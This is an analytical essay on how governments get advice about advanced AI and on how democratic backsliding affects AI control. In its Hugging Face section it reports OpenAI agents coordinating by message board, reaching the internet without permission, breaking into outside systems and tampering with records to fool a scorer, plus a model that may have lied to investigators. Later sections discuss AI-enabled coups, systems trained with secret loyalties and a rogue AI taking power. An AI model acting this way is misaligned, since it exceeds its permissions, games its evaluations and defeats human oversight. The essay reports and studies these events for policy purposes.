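Governments can draw on six main sources of technical advice about advanced AI. Two are AI safety institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two are international panels, one of about 100 experts who write the International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the other a 40-member United Nations scientific panel. The last two are independent evaluators, such as METR, and system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks when they release it.

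| Source | Legal basis | Access to models | Who pays | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry, set up without its own statute | Voluntary agreements with companies | Taxpayers | Ministers who want AI investment; companies that could withdraw access |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of the Commerce Department, set up without its own statute | Voluntary agreements with companies | Taxpayers | An administration that wants American companies to lead |
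| International AI Safety Report | Agreement between governments in 2023 | None of its own | Mainly the British government | Governments that could withdraw their backing |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | None of its own | The UN | Member states, which approve its members |
| METR and other evaluators | Agreements with companies | Whatever each agreement allows | Donors, or customers for some evaluators | The need for companies to invite them back |
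| System cards | Mostly voluntary; partly required by California law | Full | The company | Sales and competition |

Only the companies have full access to their models. The institutes and evaluators see what the companies let them see, and the international panels rely on what everyone else publishes. The six advisers therefore provide far fewer than six independent checks. If a company misunderstood its own model, all of them could repeat the mistake.

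Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on crime and national security. The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but it is now also the industry's main contact in the government. Its tasks now include assessing foreign rivals' systems and resisting foreign rules that it considers burdensome.

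Giving an agency new priorities is a policy decision and does not interfere with its findings, but the new remit makes some findings harder to take on trust. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but a foreign government would have good reason to want a second opinion from a body that does not also promote American technology.

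Unlike the international panels, system cards are written by the people who know the most about the model, but those people work for a company that may lose money if they report a danger. Companies do publish some unwelcome results. In 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report with each new advanced model and to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public reports cover only released models, so they would not have covered the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

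Both international panels summarise existing research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the European Union, backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one. That same month, the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Many American allies voted in favour.

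The American government argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate and should not dictate how countries govern AI. That is a reasonable view of who should make the rules, but the panel assesses evidence, and its reports are not binding. The refusal matters because most leading developers are American, and the government with the most legal power over them endorses neither panel. Its officials can still read what the panels publish.

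### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this system because several organisations investigated it and published dates. Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
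| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills, but advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken over a server the agents used, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had done it |
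| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published separate reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had collected, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The programmer Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

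Companies can report only the dangers they know about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognise the agents' message board, or its significance, in early July, although other staff had seen such a board in May. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A law requiring OpenAI to tell the government about known dangers might have achieved little in June, because nobody with the authority to report the danger had understood that it existed.

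Once OpenAI did understand, it could act alone, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. This is an exception to the premise that prevention takes collective action. The premise holds better when several companies are racing, because each may fear that pausing would only help the others.

METR's report comes closest to an independent finding of fact. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

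OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry could cover, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove any information that was not already public, and it limited how many of the agents' thoughts the investigators could quote directly. The investigators write that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a report is harder to trust when its investigators need the company they are investigating to invite them back.

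The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the evidence, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making several errors and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

Some of the facts are still solid, because Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same credentials and the same outside account in their separate records, and neither had an interest in protecting the other. When the investigators complained about missing data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, although it was free to refuse.

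The two August reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were mainly cheating by looking for the solutions to their test. METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both reports mention attempts to tamper with records, so this is partly a difference in emphasis. But a regulator who accepts OpenAI's explanation will want the answers better secured, while one who accepts METR's will worry more about whether tests of AI can be trusted at all.

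Hugging Face disclosed the attack within three days of its end, OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, and the independent report took about six weeks. This was faster than most accident inquiries, but still slower than the attack, which took three days.

Few people now dispute that the break-in happened, but they disagree about what it shows about OpenAI. The company calls it an outlier that required a rare combination of events. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An agreed record of incidents would help settle the argument. After the attack, METR urged companies to keep such records and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigations, The Decoder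 reports.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government in September.

The gap of about three months does not by itself show that OpenAI concealed anything. After the July attack it searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour, so it may have discovered the June access late. Whether it concealed the access depends on when somebody at the company first understood what had happened, which outsiders cannot work out from the date of the report. If OpenAI knew in June, it withheld information from a government about that government's own system, but if it learned in September, it reported promptly and the failure was in its monitoring.

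The two cases also differ in who supplied the facts. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it publicly, so OpenAI's later account could be compared with an independent one. In the Australian case, the report came from the company whose agents had gained access. Officials could check its account against their own records, but only where those records covered the events. A government in that position has to decide how much of the company's account to believe before it can decide what to do.

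### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

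The accord is voluntary. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it creates no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. The case for this light approach is that the companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and a detailed rulebook could soon be obsolete.

But the promise means little unless "independent" is defined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could both keep it with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards it was checking, or might leave the most serious risks out of the contract. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter standards, but her objection is sound.

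The accord followed a June order that set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine advanced models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The day after that order, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Congress will find it hard to judge a company's proposal if much of what it knows about the technology comes from that company.

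Trump announced a further source of advice on 4 October, a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the Force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review.

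Clayton and his colleagues have access to intelligence and to the president, and both could be valuable in an emergency. But Trump has asked the Force to keep America ahead in AI, and its leaders can be dismissed by him or are politically close to him. If they find that a leading American model is too dangerous to release, they will have to tell the president who gave them that goal. The Force would be more credible if it published its evidence along with its conclusions.

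### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

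UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two levels of access below METR's. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. METR also lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have, and is there at Anthropic's invitation.

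OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme the company announced on 16 November is more limited and covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

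Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for the nonprofit's staff to spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve these staff, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The staff accept no payment and will disclose any access that OpenAI refuses, but they may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

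Under that rule, Transluce could not have told the public or a government what it found about the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The rule keeps outsiders from learning about the systems they cannot test themselves.

Commercial ties can also make evaluators less independent. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that its founders value their independence, but an auditor that its client might buy still has a potential conflict of interest.

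OpenAI has reasonable replies to some of these complaints. No standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and the company says it expects to deepen the relationships over time and assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz, a critic, thinks all four assessors are good choices and is glad the programme exists. But OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, one of whom had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. The three say they fear the company is retreating from its promise. Their dismissal could make other employees more cautious about what they tell the assessors, though it doesn't prove that the company is retreating.

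For now, the arrangements give governments better evidence than system cards alone, but governments have no right to that evidence, and the companies could end the arrangements.

### When the experts disagree

All of this assumes that governments have something to learn from experts. Sceptics object that AI experts disagree about catastrophe far more than epidemiologists disagree about measles. They argue that because there is no consensus, a politician who doubts the warnings is not rejecting science.

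Leading AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, as they did to electricity.

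In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 published AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that the long-run outcome of AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and skill at building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects, so the survey is better evidence of disagreement among researchers than of the actual risk.

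A government can act without a consensus, however, if people who disagree about the future accept the same measurements. Suppose one official puts the chance that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen at 1%, and another puts it at 20%. An institute then tests the model, and the test raises an alarm. Both officials accept that this test raises an alarm for 90% of models with the dangerous ability and for 10% of models without it. They should now revise their estimates:

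- First official: (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = about 8%
- Second official: (0.20 × 0.9) ÷ (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1) = about 69%

They are still far apart, but if both think a 5% chance justifies delaying the release, they now agree on what to do, which they did not before the test.

The calculation works only if both officials believe the institute about the test and its error rates. The result will not change the first official's mind if that official suspects that the testers exaggerate dangers to win a bigger budget, or the second's if that official suspects that the company chose an easy test. Trustworthy testers therefore matter more when experts disagree, because officials cannot simply follow the majority.

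Experts disagree most about whether future systems will escape human control, and shared measurements help least with that question because nobody can test systems that do not yet exist. The attack on Hugging Face has not settled it either. People who already feared such systems can point out that 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered. Sceptics can reply that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and set some of the agents an impossible task. Both statements are true, and legislators can use both when deciding how companies should run such tests.

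## Democratic backsliding and the control of powerful AI

Legislators who know the facts about a dangerous AI system can do little if the president ignores their laws and judges are afraid to enforce them. Democratic backsliding weakens the checks that legislatures and courts place on people in office, so it could make AI harder to control even where scientists are honest and the public believes them.

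### How backsliding works

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), defines backsliding as the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. She argues that its methods have changed since the Cold War. Officers who overthrow a government now usually promise to hold elections, which she calls a promissory coup. Elected leaders more often remove the checks on their power one at a time, which she calls executive aggrandizement, and seldom suspend the constitution overnight. Governments that once faked the count on election day now tend to harass their opponents long before the vote.

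Hungary is a standard example of democratic backsliding. Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, then used constitutional changes and ordinary laws to weaken the courts, the press and civil society (Political Violence at a Glance, *The Anatomy of Backsliding*). *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), a study of 16 cases, concludes that small steps like these divide and disorient the opposition. It also identifies polarisation and leaders' control of the legislature as causes of backsliding.

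### Is the world becoming less democratic?

The best-known figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project in which thousands of experts rate countries. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections and the checks on a government between them. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. In V-Dem's classification, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

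The apparent size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the index has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak, to about its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak, to its 1978 level. Much of the difference is due to India. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion between 2016 and 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that drop.

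Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, doubt that democracy has declined much worldwide. They looked at indicators that require little judgement, such as whether the ruling party loses elections. Ruling parties have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders have not become more likely to evade term limits. More journalists are in jail, but fewer are killed for their work. These results may differ from experts' ratings because leaders have switched to subtler methods, or because years of gloomy news have made the experts harsher. Little and Meng think the second explains at least some of the gap.

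V-Dem's researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues). They argue that the answer depends on the definition of democracy, because today's leaders mostly weaken courts, the press and civil society, and election results don't capture this well. They add that V-Dem's experts rate specific matters, such as election violence, and never democracy as a whole, which should limit how much a general mood affects the ratings.

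*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the mood theory on 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. A random half answered a question about the global trend before rating their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same prompt did make experts gloomier about the quality of their country's restaurants (0.63 against 0.71). The small difference in democracy ratings offers some reassurance, but one survey question is a weak substitute for years of alarming headlines. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, and several of the researchers work on the project.

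The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about whether they show a decline. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable data to predict the experts' scores in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. Little and Meng reply in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that the resulting trend is almost identical to their own and well within the margin of error, although Weitzel and colleagues present it as evidence of decline. Little and Meng add that none of their critics disputes the stability of electoral competition. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way agree in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* that early claims of a global decline were overstated, but accept that some established democracies backslid in the 2010s.

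For AI, the global average matters less than what happens in the few countries that build the most powerful systems. Little and Meng's data end around 2021, so they don't cover the United States under Trump's second administration. Nord and colleagues find that American elections have stayed stable, but that Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third on their scale in 2025, to its lowest point in over 100 years. Trump's supporters would describe much of this differently, arguing that the Constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch and that unelected officials had escaped his control.

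A measure based on elections would miss a change like this. Yet most oversight of AI companies falls to legislatures, courts and journalists, because voters get a say only every few years and companies release new models every few months. The decline of these institutions is also the hardest to measure objectively.

### Four ways to lose control

No study has yet shown that backsliding caused an AI accident, or compared how safely AI companies behave under different kinds of government, so the evidence for each possible mechanism has to come from single cases or other fields.

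Weak courts and regulators are the most obvious problem. A company that breaks a safety rule has little to fear if the judge and the regulator both answer to a leader who wants its product. Nord and colleagues find that over the past decade the rule of law has worsened in 22 countries and improved in seven. The court order that restored the American vaccine schedule is a recent example of judges checking a government. Regulators can be easier to bring under control. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. His claim that a president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power is a serious constitutional argument, but commissioners who can be dismissed at any time may hesitate to investigate a company the president likes. There is no evidence yet on whether such dismissals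 make AI companies less careful.

Backsliding also makes it harder for journalists and whistleblowers to expose failures. Government censorship of the media has worsened in 44 countries over ten years, and self-censorship by journalists in 39, according to Nord and colleagues. The press has already acted as a check on an AI company. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Within about a week OpenAI said it would release former employees from those terms. Such a quick response seems unlikely in a country where the government censors stories about companies it favours, though this is only one case.

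A third danger is that leaders hear only good news. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, which governments cannot easily fake. He estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. Some of this exaggeration is meant for the public, but a leader who punishes bad news will also be misled by his own officials. Democratic leaders can punish bad news too. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. He called the figures rigged without producing evidence, though the revisions to earlier months were unusually large. The firing might discourage officials from reporting that an American AI model is dangerous, but nobody has documented such a case.

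The best direct evidence concerns governments that want AI to help them stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers. A government in this position has a reason to promote the technology and little reason to let an independent body restrict it. But a model that could help design a pathogen is very different from facial recognition, and a ruler who welcomes facial recognition may still fear such a model.

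### Do democracies handle disasters better?

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that rulers who face elections and a free press have a strong incentive to prevent famine, and that the press also warns them when one is coming. He mainly contrasted India after independence with China, where tens of millions of people starved between 1958 and 1961. Local officials there exaggerated their harvests, and at the height of the famine the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

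Critics have found exceptions to Sen's claim, though these depend on how famine and democracy are defined. Olivier Rubin points to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Others object that the claim reveals little about causes, because most democracies are rich enough to avoid famine anyway. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess avoided part of this problem by comparing Indian states. They found that state governments responded more to floods and falls in food production when more of their residents read newspapers.

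Sen accepted that India did much worse against ordinary hunger than against famine. He and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's death rate was higher than China's, as many extra people died in India every eight years as in the whole Chinese famine. Elections seem to protect people best from disasters that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on somebody, such as a widely reported famine. A slowly growing risk inside an AI company's data centre does not fit that description, so Sen's argument applies better to responding to an AI-enabled catastrophe than to preventing one.

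The evidence from COVID-19 is less favorable to democracies. Many of the official figures that made autocracies look much better were wrong. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak (2021) compared reported COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, which are harder to hide. Excess deaths were about 14 times the official toll in Belarus and about 50 times in Nicaragua. However, Peru, a democracy, had one of the highest rates of excess death in the world. Guilhem Cassan and Milan Van Steenvoort (2021) found that death rates no longer differed by type of government once they accounted for countries' existing characteristics, but Jain, Clarke and Beaney (2022) found fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries. Together, the studies do not establish that either kind of government saved more lives.

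China's response to COVID-19 showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of authoritarian government. It kept infections extremely low for almost three years, then dropped its controls in December 2022 although many old people had not had enough vaccine doses. One study estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths (range 0.71 to 4.43 million) among people aged 30 and over in the next two months, far above the official count. That is about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people in China, compared with more than 3 reported COVID-19 deaths per 1,000 in the United States over the whole pandemic. The American failure was probably greater, although the American government was more honest about it.

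Authoritarian governments have a clearer disadvantage at the start of an outbreak. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about an illness resembling SARS. China did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Shengjie Lai and colleagues later estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had introduced them three weeks earlier. Concealment caused only part of the delay, because doctors were also unsure what they were seeing.

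An older case is closer to what people fear from AI. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. An elected government might also have tried to hide an accident in a secret programme, just as wartime censors in several democracies played down the influenza of 1918. But to keep the accident hidden for 13 years, such a government would have had to silence reporters, opposition politicians and the victims' lawyers.

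### The case for a strong government

Some people would draw the opposite lesson, that democracy is too slow to control a technology that changes so quickly. An authoritarian state can stop a dangerous project without waiting for a court or a legislature. In January 2020 the Chinese government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, with a few hours' notice. That November, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, one of the country's most powerful technology companies, two days before trading was due to start. If an AI system started copying itself across the country's data centres, being able to switch them all off that afternoon could matter more than having a free press.

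China also wrote binding rules for AI quickly. Its regulations on public chatbots took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The European Union took more than three years to turn a proposal into law, and the United States Congress has not passed a general AI law. Companies in a democracy can lobby legislators, fund those legislators' opponents and sue. A government that doesn't depend on companies' money may find it easier to restrict them.

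The laws themselves give this argument only partial support. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Government | Type | Main binding rules | Rules on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | Rules since 2022 on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and public chatbots | Mostly non-binding guidance |
| European Union | Mostly democracies | AI Act of 2024, with duties phased in over several years | Makers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
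| United States | Electoral democracy | No general federal law; some state laws | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| South Korea | Democracy | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Safety duties for the largest models |
| Britain | Democracy | No general AI law | None specific to advanced AI |

China was the fastest to regulate AI, but its binding rules mainly concern what the public can see. Companies must register their algorithms, label synthetic content and keep chatbots from undermining state power. The 2023 rules exempt systems that companies develop or use but don't offer to the public, so the rules would not have covered a Chinese equivalent of the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The European and Californian rules came later but address catastrophic risks more directly.

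Five governments are too few to prove much about types of regime, and the democracies differ from each other at least as much as they differ from China. The text of a law is also weak evidence of how it is enforced. China can probably enforce its rules more forcefully than any of the others, and could extend them to catastrophic risks within months if its leaders chose to. But authoritarian control depends on those leaders recognising the danger, and if they want the dangerous system for themselves, nobody else in the country can stop them.

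### When the leader is the danger

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The people most likely to do this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do all of this work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

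South Korea showed how much this consent can matter. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Three weeks after the declaration, the same parliament passed the country's AI law.

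Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could insist that military robots and government AI systems obey him personally. As commander-in-chief, he might have a plausible legal reason.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to serve him while pretending to serve everyone. If those systems then helped to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on, eventually into the systems that armies buy.
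- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, write propaganda or hack the army's machines.

Coups have succeeded without control of the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers were enough in Dahomey in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981, because other forces did not intervene.

Backsliding and AI would weaken the same barrier. Suppose that a coup succeeds only if every one of 20 commanders obeys an illegal order, and that each has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them do is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. Now suppose that a president has spent years promoting loyalists, so that each commander has a 98% chance of obeying, or that AI has replaced all but three of the commanders:

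| | 20 commanders needed | 3 commanders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each obeys with a 90% chance | 12% | 73% |
| Each obeys with a 98% chance | 67% | 94% |

These numbers are invented, and real commanders do not decide independently. Each watches the others, so one commander's decision to refuse or give in can lead many others to do the same. But the table illustrates why a country that has already lost its independent officers, judges and officials would have less protection left for AI to remove.

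Weakened checks would also help a plotter in other ways. A legislature that had stopped questioning the president might let him or her put all advanced AI development under one agency, as Davidson and colleagues imagine in several of their scenarios. A leader who controlled the AI safety institute could choose who tested the army's AI systems for secret loyalties. Cheap AI labour would also let a government make full use of surveillance and legal powers that it already has but lacks the staff to exercise fully. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a similar concern, that AI could make existing autocracies more stable and turn some democracies into autocracies.

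There are good reasons to be cautious about this argument. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say this is far beyond the systems of 2025. They give no overall probability of a coup and don't say how many leaders would attempt one. Armies are usually careful about giving machines control of weapons, and several competing AI companies could monitor each other.

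*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one must explain why the usual ways of correcting mistakes would fail. Davidson and colleagues' explanation is that the people who would normally correct mistakes would have been replaced. This explanation is coherent, but nobody can test it until much more capable AI systems exist.

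A human coup might also give a rogue AI an opportunity to take power. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *AI-enabled coups*, argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and could not easily ask other people to help control it. The AI might then take power from the plotter. This danger would be more sudden than a gradual loss of human influence, and it would remove the people best placed to notice that something had gone wrong.

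### What is left of the fourth premise

The fourth premise is that institutional decline harms prevention and response more than it reduces the hazard. COVID-19 does not support a strong version of this premise for democracy, in which less democratic countries cope worse with disasters in general. An authoritarian government that has recognised a danger and wants to stop it may respond as effectively as a democracy, and sometimes faster.

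The premise holds up much better for the period before anyone in power admits there is a problem. The Chinese famine, the first weeks in Wuhan and the leak at Sverdlovsk all involved officials who hid bad news or punished people who reported it. This stage is unusually important for AI because the evidence of danger may exist only inside one company or ministry. A country that loses its independent courts and press is therefore likely to become worse at prevention, even if it responds to visible emergencies as well as before.

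Backsliding also differs from a loss of trust in science because it can increase the hazard itself. When courts and legislatures can no longer stop a leader, he has more reason to expect that an attempt to seize power with AI would succeed, and so to try. If AI ever becomes capable enough for such an attempt, a government could respond very well to pandemics and still be the main threat to its own citizens.

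## Access to reliable information

A government with honest scientists and independent courts can still fail to stop a catastrophe if the people who have to act lack reliable information. This can happen in three ways: nobody produces the information, it doesn't reach those people, or they don't believe it.

Missing data and public distrust need different remedies. A campaign against false rumours will not help a health agency detect viruses if it has stopped testing sewage for them, and more testing will not help much if half the country thinks the agency made up the results.

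### Deleted data and missing data

On 31 January 2025 American health agencies took down thousands of web pages and several large datasets, including a long-running survey of teenagers' health. They were carrying out an order from Trump to remove what he called gender ideology from federal documents. A doctors' group sued, and on 11 February a judge ordered the agencies to restore the pages that the group's members relied on. Some restored pages now carry a notice that the administration rejects their content.

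Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim examined 232 federal health datasets for *The Lancet* in 2025 and found that agencies had substantially altered 114 of them, mostly by replacing the word "gender" with "sex". Agencies recorded the change in only 15 of the 114. Even small edits like these give researchers less reason to trust the rest of a dataset when they can't see what was changed.

Deleted files are fairly easy to replace if somebody has a copy, and Harvard Law School's library copied more than 311,000 datasets from the US government's main data site in early 2025. Data that nobody collects is a worse problem, because no archive can supply it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not survey households during the government shutdown of October 2025, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month.

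Some monitoring has also shrunk. In July 2025 the CDC cut the number of germs that its FoodNet programme must track from eight to two. It said that funding had not kept pace with costs and that other systems still cover the other six. In May that year the federal weather agency stopped updating its list of disasters costing at least $1 billion, citing changed priorities and staffing. Serious critics had argued that the list partly measured the growth of property in risky places. Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the scientist who had run the list and revived it that October.

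Disease surveillance is much harder to replace from outside government than a list of storms. A nonprofit can rebuild the list from insurance records, but it can't require hospitals to report infections.

### Local news and the platforms

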